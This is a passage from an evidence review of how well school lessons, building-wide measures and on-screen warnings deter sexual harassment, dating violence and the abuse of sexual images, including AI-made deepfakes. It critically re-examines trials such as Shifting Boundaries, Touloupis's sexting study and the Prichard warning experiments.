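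The UK government cites a second review, of 32 evaluations, in which 53% of the programmes had positive effects on dating violence. Quinones and Navarro counted reductions in perpetration in 11 of 14 studies, though some of these reductions occurred in only one sex or age group. The counts vary widely depending on which studies are included and how success is defined, so the pooled odds ratios are a better guide to how well the programmes work.

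### Lessons on the law and lessons on relationships

Almost all of these programmes mix several kinds of teaching. Taylor and colleagues tested two kinds separately in an experiment that is probably the most direct test of consequence education in this field. They ran it in the winter of 2006–07 with 1,639 pupils aged 11 to 13 at seven middle schools in the suburbs of Cleveland, Ohio. *Effects of Gender Violence/Harassment Prevention Programming in Middle Schools* (Taylor, Stein and Burden, 2010) is the journal version.

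The researchers randomly assigned 29 classes to lessons on law and justice, 28 to lessons on relationships and 66 to no programme. Both programmes had five lessons of about 40 minutes, usually one a week. An educator from the local rape crisis centre taught most of the lessons.

The law and justice lessons covered the definitions of sexual assault and harassment, the relevant laws, the penalties, and research on what happens to people who commit these acts. The relationships lessons covered how to set boundaries, how to tell wanted from unwanted behaviour, and how a bystander can step in. Both programmes opened with the same activity on personal boundaries, after which the law and justice classes discussed the consequences of breaking rules and the relationships classes discussed how to notice that someone has crossed a boundary.

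Taylor and colleagues took care to keep the relationships classes separate from teaching about the law. If a pupil in a relationships class asked about the law, the teacher was supposed to promise to answer another time and have the pupil write the question down.

Pupils filled in questionnaires before the lessons, straight afterwards and about six months later. The table shows how each programme group differed from the classes with no programme.

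| Outcome | Law and justice | Relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the law and of what counts as abuse | Better at both later surveys | No change |
| Attitudes (six scales) | Four better straight afterwards, two better at six months | One better at both surveys, another slightly worse at six months |
| Sexual harassment, committed or suffered | No change | No change |
| Willingness to step in as a bystander | No change | No change |
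| Violence between peers | Less non-sexual violence committed at six months | Less sexual violence suffered at six months |
| Dating violence committed | More at both surveys | More straight afterwards |

The law and justice lessons taught pupils the law. On a test of ten true-or-false statements, their classes got about one more answer right than classes with no programme, and they kept almost all of this advantage for six months. One of the statements was that nothing you say or do can count as harassment if you are only joking, an excuse that makers of AI images also use. Most of the gains in attitudes disappeared within six months. For example, pupils who took the lessons were less inclined to blame girls for harassment straight afterwards, but six months later they no longer differed from pupils who had no programme.

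The most relevant finding here is that neither programme changed how many pupils said they had harassed others, or how often. The questionnaire listed 14 acts of harassment, including spreading sexual rumours about someone and showing or leaving sexual pictures of them. Taylor and colleagues had expected that the law and justice lessons could change behaviour only if they first increased knowledge. Knowledge did increase, but reported harassment did not change.

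The trial cannot rule out a small benefit. Taylor and colleagues planned it to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, but fewer than a quarter of the classes received the law and justice lessons, so a comparison of those classes alone was less likely to detect an effect that size. The trial could have missed an effect of 0.15, which is typical of programmes against bullying. All three kinds of class were also in the same schools, so pupils may have told friends in other classes what they had learned, making the groups more alike.

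Teachers noticed some differences that the questionnaires did not cover. Pupils asked the most questions in the law and justice lessons, especially about rape laws and consensual sex, and these lessons made the teachers most uncomfortable. Health teachers in one district found that pupils responded better to the word "boundary" than to "rules", which put them on the defensive.

### Why pupils reported more dating violence

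Straight after the lessons, both programme groups reported more violence towards people they had dated than the comparison group did. Six months later, the difference was still significant for the law and justice group but not for the relationships group. This pattern does not by itself establish that lessons on penalties do lasting harm and lessons on relationships do none.

The figures do not support this conclusion, because the two programmes had nearly the same result and only one happened to reach statistical significance. The questionnaire asked about seven kinds of violent act. At six months, pupils in the law and justice group reported an average of 0.083 more kinds since the lessons than the comparison group did, or about one extra kind for every 12 pupils. For the two programme groups combined, the difference was 0.072. The two groups were about the same size, so the figure for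 the relationships group must have been roughly 0.06.

It is less clear why both groups reported more violence than the comparison group. Taylor and colleagues think the lessons may have taught pupils to recognise violence in acts they had earlier seen as normal. A pupil who had slapped a boyfriend might have left this out of the first questionnaire but included it in the second.

Pupils' answers about their whole lives give this explanation some support. Straight after the lessons, the two programme groups together reported 0.097 more kinds of dating violence over their lifetimes than the comparison group, but only 0.068 more since the lessons had begun. An act committed since then can't raise the lifetime total by more than it raises the recent one, so the remaining 0.029 must come from older incidents that pupils had not mentioned before, or from chance, which could easily produce a gap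 of that size.

The groups also differed in dating experience at the start. In the comparison group, 53% of pupils had ever gone out with someone for more than a week, compared with about 61% in the programme groups. Pupils with more dating experience have more opportunities to be violent towards a partner. Taylor and colleagues adjusted their results for each pupil's earlier answers about violence, but not for dating experience.

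Chance may also have played a part. Taylor and colleagues ran more than 400 statistical models. At a 5% threshold, about 20 of these would look significant even if the lessons had no effect, so the team gave most weight to results that passed a stricter 1% threshold. None of the six-month results for dating violence passed it, but six of the 27 results from straight after the lessons did, so chance is a weaker explanation for the early rise.

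Pupils in the programme groups did not report suffering more dating violence. Because victims usually know they have been hit, this is some evidence that the rise was not real, but it is weaker than it would be in many other trials. The researchers assigned classes rather than schools, so the partner of a pupil in a law and justice class could well have been in a comparison class or at another school.

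Better reporting and the difference in dating experience together seem the most likely explanation, but some real harm is possible. Taylor and colleagues mention an earlier programme after which some boys' answers moved in the wrong direction, perhaps because the lessons had made them defensive.

If the lessons did make pupils more willing to report what they had done, the finding on harassment is also harder to interpret, because harassment could have fallen a little while pupils admitted to a larger share of it, leaving the reported amount unchanged. The apparent benefits need the same caution as the apparent harm, since the fall in violence towards peers in the law and justice group was significant only at the 5% level (p = 0.036), much like the rise in dating violence.

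### Lessons compared with measures across the school

Taylor, Stein and colleagues (2013) next tested whether changes outside the classroom would do more. *Shifting Boundaries* randomly assigned 30 middle schools in New York City to receive classroom lessons, building-wide measures, both or neither. The trial covered 2,655 pupils in 117 classes in the 2009–10 school year, again in sixth and seventh grade.

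The six lessons came from the parts of the two Cleveland programmes that pupils had received best. They covered the laws on dating violence and harassment, the consequences for people who commit them, personal boundaries, and the role of bystanders. The trial therefore tested teaching about consequences combined with other material, which is how schools usually provide it.

The building measures had three parts. Pupils marked on a map where in their school they felt unsafe, and the school sent more staff or security officers to those places. If one pupil was bothering another, the school could issue a temporary stay-away order, similar to a court's restraining order. Posters encouraged pupils to report abuse to staff.

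In a short summary with the same title, Taylor and Stein give the results six months after the programme. Schools with the building measures, with or without the lessons, had 26–34% less sexual harassment and 32–47% less sexual violence between peers than schools with no programme. The building measures on their own also reduced physical and sexual dating violence by about half. The lessons on their own were not effective.

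This is the second randomised trial in which lessons covering the law and the consequences did not reduce sexual harassment. The researchers calculated that they could detect differences of about 8% between groups, so the lessons may have had a smaller effect. But the lessons were clearly less effective than the building measures, which worked even in schools where pupils had no lessons.

The building measures may have worked by making punishment more certain and quicker. A pupil who sees a teacher in the corridor has reason to expect to be caught if he harasses someone, and a school can order him to stay away from another pupil much sooner than a court could convict him. That explanation fits Nagin's view that police deter crime mainly by being visibly present. But the measures could also have worked without deterring anyone through fear of punishment. An order to stay away keeps two pupils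 apart, and a teacher in the corridor can stop an incident before it gets serious. Schools received all three measures as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered.

It is also unclear how much pupils learned. Taylor and Stein state that lessons and building measures together increased knowledge of the law and the consequences, but CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, reports no significant difference in knowledge between these pupils and the comparison group. Taylor and Stein also state that the building measures alone, without lessons, improved pupils' intentions to avoid violence and to step in as bystanders.

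The programme would probably have smaller effects elsewhere. Only seven or eight schools received each version, so one or two unusual schools could have influenced the results. A fall of a third or a half is also much larger than the average Piolanti and Foran found, and surprisingly large effects often shrink when researchers repeat the experiment. The groups also differed at the start in ethnic background, dating history and earlier violence, though the researchers adjusted for this.

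Taylor and Stein also acknowledge three results that don't fit the others. In one, pupils reported fewer incidents of peer violence in total, but a larger share of pupils reported at least one incident.

But the fall is unlikely to be due to pupils hiding more. The posters urged them to report abuse, which would tend to raise the number who say in a survey that they were victims. Pupils reported suffering less harassment as well as committing less.

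A later experiment by the same team gave all 23 participating New York schools some version of the programme. It had no comparison group without a programme, so it could not confirm that the building measures work. However, the measures cost schools very little extra, according to *Shifting Boundaries* (2011), the final report on the 2009–10 trial.

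## Evaluations that measured the abuse of sexual images

In the Cleveland trial, showing or leaving sexual pictures of someone was one of 14 acts that made up the harassment score. A lesson that halved how often students did this, but didn't affect the other 13 acts, would hardly have changed the total. Few controlled studies have measured the abuse of sexual images separately, and most of them are small or have serious flaws.

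### The Emory evidence map

The most complete list of such studies is in *Building safer digital spaces* (Evans, Hadd and colleagues, 2025), from Emory University in the United States. The researchers searched eight databases in June 2025 for controlled studies of programmes against technology-facilitated gender-based violence, which includes online harassment, abuse of a partner by phone and threats to share intimate images. They found 27 randomised trials, eight non-randomised studies with a comparison group, and two systematic reviews. Young people took part in 22 of these 37.

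The table gives the results for the types of abuse closest to image abuse. "No effect" means that the study found no significant difference.

| Type of abuse | Effect on committing it | Effect on suffering it |
|---|---|---|
| Online abuse of a partner | 8 studies: 1 beneficial, 6 no effect, 1 adverse | 10 studies: 1 beneficial, 8 no effect, 1 adverse |
| Grooming (an adult winning a child's trust in order to abuse them) | 3 studies: 1 beneficial, 2 no effect | 7 studies: 2 beneficial, 5 no effect |
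| Online sexual harassment | 1 study: no effect | 3 studies: 2 beneficial, 1 no effect |
| Unwanted sexting | 1 study: beneficial | 1 study: beneficial |
| Cyber sexual abuse | 1 study: adverse | None |
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 studies: 3 beneficial, 1 mixed, 1 no effect | None |

The results for child sexual abuse material look encouraging, but the programmes on grooming and abuse material ranged from warnings shown before someone enters a website to months of psychosocial support, so their results are a poor guide to the effect of a lesson.

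Counting results this way is crude because small trials often miss modest benefits. A typical dating violence trial has a 28% chance of detecting one. If the eight studies of online partner abuse had the same chance, about six would find no benefit even if every programme worked a little. Six found none, so the count is consistent with small benefits as well as with no benefit.

Many of the studies also stopped measuring early. Ten took their last measurement straight after the programme and nine a month later, and the longest follow-up was a year. Few pupils will have a real opportunity to pass on a classmate's nude in any given month. Fewer than half of the randomised trials described how they randomised people.

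The map leaves out 138 studies that dealt only with cyberbullying, partly because Evans and colleagues had a tight deadline and partly because many reviews already cover those studies. Some of them may have asked pupils about humiliating pictures, so the map could be missing relevant results. The map also exists in a version with 41 studies, hosted on the Sexual Violence Research Initiative's web page *Evidence Gap Map*. That version still has only one study each on unwanted sexting and cyber sexual abuse.

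The Emory brief does not name the studies it counts. The one it counts as showing a benefit for unwanted sexting is probably a Greek trial that measured both sending and receiving. The one it counts as showing an adverse effect is almost certainly an American trial of a programme for young men, which found an adverse difference on an outcome with the same name as the brief's.

### A Greek trial of lessons on non-consensual sexting

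Sexting is sending sexual messages or pictures by phone or online. In *School prevention of non-consensual sexting among middle adolescents*, Touloupis (2024) tested eight hours of lessons meant to prevent abusive sexting. The 280 pupils were about 15 years old and attended nine schools in Athens; 131 took the lessons and 149 did not.

The lessons came from TABBY, a European programme against cyberbullying. Touloupis kept only one of its four videos, "Joke or Serious Crime", in which someone passes on half-naked pictures of a girl at school. Teachers then covered the risks of sexting, the law, gender stereotypes and sexual ethics, and ran activities on healthy ways to deal with sexual thoughts. These lessons were closer to consequence education about sexual images than anything in the cyberbullying trials, although the law was again only one of several topics.

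Pupils answered four questions on each of three behaviours: sending sexual messages or pictures to make someone feel bad, receiving them, and forwarding other people's. The answers ran from 0 (never) to 3 (more than ten times). The last column of the table shows the difference between the two groups at six months, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Behaviour | Lessons: before, six months after | No lessons: before, six months after | Difference at six months (g) |
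|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | 1.49, 1.08 | 1.39, 1.37 | −0.22 |
| Receiving | 1.43, 1.02 | 1.44, 1.40 | −0.39 |
| Forwarding | 1.31, 1.04 | 1.14, 1.16 | −0.11 |

Forwarding, the behaviour in the video and the one most like passing on a fake nude, shows the smallest difference, −0.11. The confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to +0.13, even if pupils in the same school are treated as independent.

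The two groups also started at different levels. Pupils who took the lessons scored 0.17 points higher on forwarding than the other group beforehand and 0.12 points lower six months later, so more than half of the 0.29-point shift was the original gap closing. Groups that start with unusually high scores tend to drift back towards the average even without lessons.

Touloupis nevertheless reports enormous effects. The measure is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in scores that the programme explains once other sources of variation are set aside. It follows directly from the test statistic F and its two degrees of freedom:

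partial η² = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

For forwarding, F is 4.193 with 3 and 277 degrees of freedom. That gives 12.58 / 289.58 = 0.043, but the article prints 0.399.

| Behaviour | F (3, 277) | Printed partial η² | Recalculated partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | 4.149 | 0.403 | 0.043 |
| Receiving | 5.837 | 0.454 | 0.059 |
| Forwarding | 4.193 | 0.399 | 0.043 |

To produce an effect of 0.4, F would have to be about 60. The article's second set of tests, which uses a statistical correction, has the same problem. These tests imply effects of 0.06 to 0.08, but the article prints 0.38 to 0.43. Two p-values are also wrong. The article prints p-values below 0.001 for sending and forwarding, but the F values correspond to a p of about 0.007, which is still significant.

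Some of the standard deviations are also puzzling. The article reports values of 1.99, 2.08 and 2.32, but if the scores are averages on the scale from 0 to 3, no standard deviation can be much above 1.5. These values would be possible if the scores are totals of the four answers, from 0 to 12. The article does not make clear whether the scores are averages or totals. If they are averages, the typical pupil in both groups had done these things repeatedly, but if they are totals, such behaviour was fairly rare.

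The timing of the surveys raises a bigger doubt than the arithmetic. Every survey asked about "the last year". The lessons took place in November 2022 and the first survey afterwards was in mid-December, so at least ten of the twelve months it covered had passed before the first lesson. Even if every pupil had stopped on the first day, the number of incidents over the year should have fallen by only about an eighth, but the score for sending fell by a third. By June 2023, more than half of the year covered came after the lessons, so a real change in behaviour should have shown up more strongly. Instead, the scores for sending and forwarding had risen slightly. Pupils may have answered about recent weeks rather than the whole year, or the lessons may have changed what they were willing to report.

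Touloupis chose the schools at random, and about a third of those approached agreed to take part. However, the article does not explain who decided which pupils took the lessons, or mention whether they were assigned at random. If keen teachers volunteered their own classes, the groups could have differed in many ways besides the lessons. The article also reports no missing data from any of the three surveys, which would be very unusual for 280 teenagers over eight months.

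The trial is therefore weak evidence that eight hours of lessons reduce the abuse of sexual images. Its results are compatible with a true effect like those in the bullying trials, but also with no effect on forwarding.

### An adverse result from a programme for young men

The American trial took place in poor neighbourhoods of Pittsburgh. In *Effect of a Community-Based Gender Norms Program on Sexual Violence Perpetration*, Miller, Jones and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 21 sites to one of two 18-hour programmes for young men aged 13 to 19. One, Manhood 2.0, covered healthy relationships, ideas about masculinity and ways to step in when friends behave badly. The other taught participants how to get and keep a job, and the researchers did not expect it to have much effect on sexual violence.

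Nine months after the programmes ended, participants in Manhood 2.0 had 1.71 times the odds of reporting cyber sexual abuse (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.82).

| Reported any cyber sexual abuse in the past nine months | Before | Nine months after |
|---|---|---|
| Manhood 2.0 | 25% | 26% |
| Job training | 25% | 16% |

Abuse fell in the job training group but did not rise in the Manhood 2.0 group. The study had no group without a programme to show what would have happened anyway. If reports would have fallen to 16% as the boys got older, Manhood 2.0 kept them high. If reports would have stayed at 25%, job training reduced them and Manhood 2.0 had no effect. Miller and colleagues suggest that job training may have eased money worries or given participants more of a stake in their future. A boy who expects to have a job also has more to lose by getting caught.

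The outcome is broader than image abuse. Participants counted as abusers if they had used a phone or the internet to press someone to talk about sex, ask someone for an unwanted sexual act, or post a nude or semi-nude picture of someone. The article does not give separate figures for posting pictures. Pestering someone by message is probably much more common than posting a nude, so most of the 26% may never have posted a picture.

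Chance could also explain the difference. Cyber sexual abuse was one of ten additional measures of violence, and the researchers did not adjust for testing so many. All ten favoured the comparison programme over Manhood 2.0, as did the main outcome, but the measures overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. About a quarter of participants dropped out by the final survey. Recruitment took place after the sites had been assigned, so the young men knew which programme they were joining, and those who signed up for a course on masculinity may have differed from those who wanted help finding work.

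Participants in Manhood 2.0 said they had become more willing to intervene when friends behaved abusively, but they did not report intervening significantly more often. This is one of the clearer findings, and a similar pattern appeared in the school trials.

### Persuading students not to sext at all

*Effectiveness of a Theory-Based Digital Animated Video Intervention* (Mansor, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) reports a better-described trial with a different aim. The researchers randomly assigned 12 diploma courses at a Malaysian college, with 300 students aged 18 to 24, to watch five animated videos or join a waiting list. The videos lasted 24 minutes in total and covered the harm sexting can do, how common it is, what other people think of it and the supposed bad character of people who do it. Over the next three months, the difference between the groups grew by 0.23 standard deviations for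 intention to sext and by 0.40 for willingness to do so if the occasion arose.

These effects are larger than the average in the bullying trials, but most students had little room to improve. The willingness questionnaire had 12 items, each scored from 1 to 6, and the median total at the start was 12, the lowest possible. At least half the students had therefore already rejected every kind of sexting on the list. On the usual reading of the statistical model, about 70% of the difference that developed between the groups came from rising scores among students waiting to see the videos, and 30% from falling scores among those who had seen them. Mansor and colleagues did not measure whether anybody sexted less.

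Nor did they measure abuse. The trial treats all sexting as a problem, including pictures that two adults exchange willingly. Less sexting could still lead to less abuse, because a picture that nobody takes cannot leak. The number of people whose own pictures get passed round depends on two things:

share of people affected = share who send a picture × share of those whose picture is passed on

*Send Me a Pic?* (Barton-Crosby, Duysak and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 survey of 5,197 British pupils aged 14 to 18. Of the girls, 20% said they had shared a nude or semi-nude picture of themselves, and 24% of those said it had then been shared with others without their consent. That is about 4.8% of all the girls. Of the boys, 13% said they had shared such a picture, and 9% of those said it had been passed on without their consent, which is about 1.2% of all the boys.

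A lesson would reduce the 4.8% to 3.6% if it persuaded a quarter of the girls who send pictures to stop, or a quarter of the people who pass pictures on. The first approach, however, relies on changing the behaviour of possible victims rather than that of the people who would abuse them.

Teaching teenagers not to sext doesn't protect them from AI-made sexual images, because a girl who has never taken a nude picture of herself is no safer than one who has. Evidence that teenagers can be persuaded not to sext is therefore almost no help in judging whether they can be persuaded not to make sexual deepfakes.

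### The English trial of lessons on nude images

A trial in England of Send Me a Pic? has a much stronger design. The programme is a set of four 45-minute lessons from the National Crime Agency, the British police body that deals with serious crime. Pupils watch short films of text conversations and discuss them. The lessons cover pressure to send pictures, how to resist friends who want others to join in, and how to challenge the sharing of someone's picture in a group chat.

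The lessons focus more on consent and peer pressure than on the law. Barton-Crosby and colleagues attribute this choice to a report by the PSHE Association, which suggested that understanding consent and healthy relationships has more influence on whether young people share nude images than knowing the law does. The trial does not test this suggestion, because no group of schools gets lessons on the law instead.

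A small pilot compared pupils' answers before and after an earlier, three-lesson version. Pupils became less inclined to blame victims, but no other outcome changed significantly. In discussion groups, though, pupils said they understood the harm better and felt more confident about telling someone. The pilot may have been too small to detect real changes, or pupils may have told the interviewers what they thought they had learned.

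For the full trial, the National Centre for Social Research, a British research institute, planned to randomly assign whole schools to two groups. One group would teach the lessons to pupils aged 12 to 14 in the spring of 2024. The other would continue its usual sex education and receive the lessons that summer. The trial mainly measures whether pupils know how to respond to image abuse, but also their confidence in supporting friends and whether they blame victims.

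NatCen's *Evaluation of Send Me a Pic?* also lists behaviour among the things it is meant to assess, but the trial's design makes a change in behaviour difficult to detect. Under the trial's plan, behaviour is expected to change one to three years after the lessons. The comparison schools were due to start teaching the lessons after about one term, which would leave no untaught group to compare with. NatCen describes the evaluation as still in progress, and no results seem to be public yet.

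Measuring knowledge instead is more practical, because a trial that counted girls whose pictures had been passed on would have to be very large. If the starting rate were about 4.8% and the lessons worked as well as the average dating violence programme (an odds ratio of 0.78), the rate would fall by about one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a trial would need roughly 6,000 girls in each group if their outcomes were independent. With 100 girls per school and the same modest clustering as in earlier examples, it would need about 18,000 in each group, or some 360 schools in total. The real number would be higher still, because the 4.8% comes from older pupils and covers everything that had ever happened to them.

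### Lessons on AI-made sexual images

No controlled evaluation of a lesson on AI-made sexual images appears to have been published in English by December 2026. None of the outcomes in the Emory map specifically covers such images, and SVRI lists deepfakes among the forms of abuse for which researchers most need to test programmes. There could be evaluations published only in Korean, or registered trials with no published results yet.

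What exists is a handful of studies of lessons on neighbouring subjects, and they mostly measure what pupils know.

- In South Korea, *Effect of a digital sexual violence prevention education program* compared fifth-graders who took lessons on digital sexual violence with others who did not, without random assignment. It measured knowledge, how children protect themselves, and digital citizenship. None of these is a count of what children do to each other.
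- In Indonesia, *Effectiveness of a school-based educational video intervention* followed 69 girls at two schools. Those who watched six videos on sexual violence through technology knew more afterwards and were more aware of the problem, but their attitudes did not differ significantly from the other girls'. With no boys in the study, it could not have tested whether the videos discourage the most likely offenders.
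- In Brazil, *Growing up without violence (GWV)* tested lessons on sexual abuse and exploitation in 60 randomly assigned schools. Pupils aged 12 to 17 in the programme schools knew no more about the risks than pupils elsewhere. The difference was 0.02 points, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.23.

The Brazilian trial deserves the most weight because it was large and randomised, although it concerned a different kind of abuse. Schools may not have taught enough of the programme for it to work. If so, a country that sends lesson plans to thousands of schools cannot assume that pupils will learn what is in them.

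England is now doing something similar with deepfakes. The PSHE Association's *Digital deception* lessons are for pupils aged about 7 to 16 and include versions for those with special educational needs. No evaluation of their effect on pupils' behaviour seems to be available.

Because the subject is now compulsory in England, researchers can no longer easily recruit schools there that will never teach it. But schools may choose the age at which they teach it, so researchers could ask a large group of them to be randomly assigned to teach it at 12 or at 14, then compare the two groups during the two years in between.

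## Evidence on warnings and threats of punishment

The best evidence for deterrence comes from experiments on adults who were about to view or share questionable sexual material. Participants saw a full-screen warning moments after a click, so it is less clear what the results imply for classroom lessons.

### Warnings on a fake website

Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues built a functioning fitness website for men and placed a fake advert for a pornography site among the real ones. Clicking on it sent visitors at random either straight to the site's entrance page or to a warning first. The entrance page had buttons for entering and leaving. The site had no pornography, and anyone who pressed "enter" got a message about maintenance. The men did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers.

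*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiment, in which researchers advertised "barely legal" pornography as a legal stand-in for sexual images of children. The performers in such pornography are adults who may look younger. In the second experiment, reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), researchers offered free pornography to men who uploaded their own sexual picture of a woman. The third, reported in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), used the "barely legal" site again to compare a threat with offers of support.

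| Site | Message | Men | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" | None | 100 | 73% |
| | Harm to viewers, or to the performers (two versions) | 74 and 65 | 62% at most |
| | Police can trace users | 81 | 51% |
| | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| Picture sharing | None | 102 | 60% |
| | Sharing sexual images of under-18s is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| | The same, with a cartoon of an arrest | 249 | 38% |
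| "Barely legal", third experiment | Police warning with a picture | 117 | 35% |
| | Offer of support | 120 | 40% |
| | Offer of support with a picture | 137 | 47% |

The sharing experiment is the closest to image-based abuse. The text warning cut the share of men who tried to enter by 17 percentage points, or more than a quarter. Men who saw it had about twice the odds of staying out as men who saw no warning (odds ratio 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.24). The cartoon made no reliable difference. These effects are much larger than those of the average school programme, and CrimeSolutions rates the warnings as effective.

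However, nobody in this experiment shared a picture. Some of the men may have had one ready to upload, while others were probably just curious about the site. The warning mentioned only pictures of people who look under 18, so it did not directly apply to a man with a picture of his adult girlfriend. Prichard and colleagues suggest that the warning made men worry more generally about whether the site was legal. They also argue that keeping men away from such a site prevents sharing even if the men had no plan to share anything. That is plausible, but the experiment did not track whether they went to another site instead.

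Part of the effect may also come from the interruption, because the warning added an extra screen and some people leave a website at every extra screen. Of the 177 men who saw the text warning, 79 never reached the entrance page. Those who did reach it were more determined to continue, since 78% of them pressed "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned men who reached the same page. To separate the effect of the threat from that of the interruption, the researchers would have needed a group that saw an extra screen with a neutral message.

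The participants were probably Australian men aged 18 to 32, although the researchers could not check. For legal and ethical reasons they could not recruit anyone under 18, but they think the results have implications for 15- to 17-year-olds. In an earlier American study, however, adolescents rated a warning that police might be called as less effective than adults did, possibly because they knew enough about technology not to believe it. That warning concerned legal pornography. Prichard and colleagues reply that their own message states a fact about the law, so teenagers have no reason to disbelieve it. But teenagers who believe that something is a crime can still doubt that anyone will find out.

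### Threats, harm and offers of help

In the first experiment, the two warnings about the police and the law had statistically significant effects, and the two warnings about harm did not. These results do not establish that fear of punishment works better than concern for others, because even the largest gap between any two warnings, 62% against 48%, could be due to chance (p is about 0.07). The groups that saw the harm warnings were also the smallest, which made an effect harder to detect.

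The harm messages were also a poor test of appeals to empathy. One warned viewers that the material might lead them to become aroused by children, which is a harm to the viewer. The other said that the people shown might suffer long-term distress, but they were adult strangers who had apparently agreed to appear. A boy with a fake nude of a girl in his class knows her and knows that she did not agree. A message about harm could therefore affect him more, or have no effect if he wants to hurt her.

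The third experiment further complicates the case for deterrence, because its message worked without mentioning punishment. The offer of support asked men whether they were concerned about their pornography use and gave a helpline's address. Only 40% of the men who saw it tried to enter, a smaller share than after the first experiment's text-only warnings about police and the law. Perhaps the message embarrassed the men or made them think somebody had noticed what they were doing. The third experiment also seems to have reused the first one's comparison group of 100 men, so the two are not independent. If those men happened to be unusually keen to enter, every message in both experiments would look more effective than it was.

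A much larger experiment also found an advantage for messages about harm, but it measured a different outcome, whether people clicked for help. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) studied Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, the part of the internet that hides users' identities. People who searched for sexual images of children saw one of nine messages, each with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. On seven days the search engine chose the message at random, showing almost 163,000 warnings in total. About 12% of people clicked for help after a neutral message. The odds were 76% higher, equivalent to a rate of roughly 20%, after a message saying that searching for such images adds to the harm to children. Messages about arrest and losing one's job did better than the neutral message but worse than the harm message.

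None of the messages detectably changed the number of such searches. Ó Ciardha and colleagues had daily totals but no data on individual users, so they could have missed a small fall. They also point out that threats of being traced are less believable on a network designed to prevent tracing. A pupil who uses a nudification tool alone at home may feel almost as safe from discovery.

### Warnings on Pornhub and Google

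The pornography site Pornhub has used such warnings on a large scale in the UK. From February 2021, it showed a message to users whose searches suggested an interest in sexual images of children. The message said that such material is illegal and linked to a confidential support service. Pornhub added a simple chatbot to the warning in March 2022. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that the share of searches that triggered the warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022. In July 2023, when the company had switched the chatbot off for a few weeks, the share was 0.088%.

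These figures suggest that the chatbot had some effect beyond that of the warning. They don't measure the effect of the warning itself, because the company supplied no data from before the warning began. The company also changed the wording twice in the two months before it switched the chatbot off, so the rise in July 2023 may have had another cause.

In the evaluation, 82% of the browsing sessions with at least one warning had only one. Scanlan and colleagues take this as a sign that most people stopped. But the figure would also include people who would have made only one such search anyway, and there were no unwarned sessions to compare with. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, so not everyone who triggered the warning was looking for illegal images. Others may have concluded that the site did not have what they wanted and looked elsewhere.

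Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, or about one for every 1,700 appearances. The response was strongest in the first three months and then declined, possibly because the same people kept seeing the same message. Some people who called the helpline were terrified of going to prison or being put on a watch list after a single warning, while others only wanted to know how to get rid of the message.

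Google changed its warning in February 2025. The old version mostly told people how to report illegal images, while the new one stressed the consequences of looking for them and offered confidential help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared nine countries that got the new version with five that had no warning before or after. The new wording reduced the share of sessions in which people searched for child sexual abuse material again by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). The study was not randomised, and news of an arrest in Denmark distorted the comparison for about two weeks. It measured the effect of replacing the old warning with the new one, so the effect of having any warning could be larger.

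*Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports interviews with men whom the police had caught with illegal images. Most had never seen a deterrent message, and those who had seen one clicked past it. The study cannot show how often warnings work, because people whom a message stopped would not have been in it.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that an on-screen warning can stop some adults from going further, at least at that moment, but much weaker evidence that it stops them for good.

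### Why a lesson is not a warning

A warning reaches people while they are deciding what to do, so they don't have to remember it. A lesson with the same wording can have a different effect because it comes earlier. A pupil who hears in October that making a sexual deepfake is a crime may have no reason to think about it again until March, when he is angry with someone or a friend dares him to make one.

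The warning also shows that something registered the click, so a person who thought he was unobserved has reason to think he is more likely to get caught than he had assumed. A teacher who describes the penalties gives pupils no such evidence, because they know the teacher would say the same whether or not the school ever found out who made an image.

The warnings were also easier to heed because the men in the experiments gave up very little. They could leave the fake site and find legal pornography within seconds, and many Pornhub users kept watching legal videos after a warning. A pupil who wants to see or humiliate one particular girl has no equally good substitute, so the same threat is less likely to deter them.

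Unlike software warnings, lessons can address acts that no software would detect, such as a boy holding up his phone on a school bus. But he would have to remember the lesson and act on it while his friends watched. In the most direct test of teaching about penalties, five lessons on the law in Cleveland improved pupils' knowledge but did not reduce the harassment they reported.

### Prison visits

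Scared Straight programmes took teenagers into prisons, where inmates described life inside, often in brutal terms. Most of the teenagers had already been in trouble or seemed likely to be. The idea was that seeing a prison would make them try hard to stay out of one.

*"Scared Straight" and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, covers nine US trials with 946 participants, nearly all male. In the seven trials whose results could be combined, young people who took part were more likely to offend afterwards than those who did not, with an odds ratio of about 1.7 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.4). If 30 in every 100 would have offended without the programme, about 42 would have offended with it.

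The trials were small and date from the 1960s to the early 1990s, so the exact size of the harm is uncertain. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a frightening enough penalty will improve teenagers' behaviour. Prison visits may fail to deter teenagers because they make punishment seem more severe but no more likely. That would not explain why the visits made things worse.

A ten-minute lesson on the law is much milder than the programmes in the review, and most of the pupils who hear it have done nothing wrong. The review is therefore weak evidence that such a lesson would increase offending. It is better evidence against making a lesson more frightening after it has failed, for instance by bringing in a prisoner to describe his sentence.

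### How young offenders learn the risk

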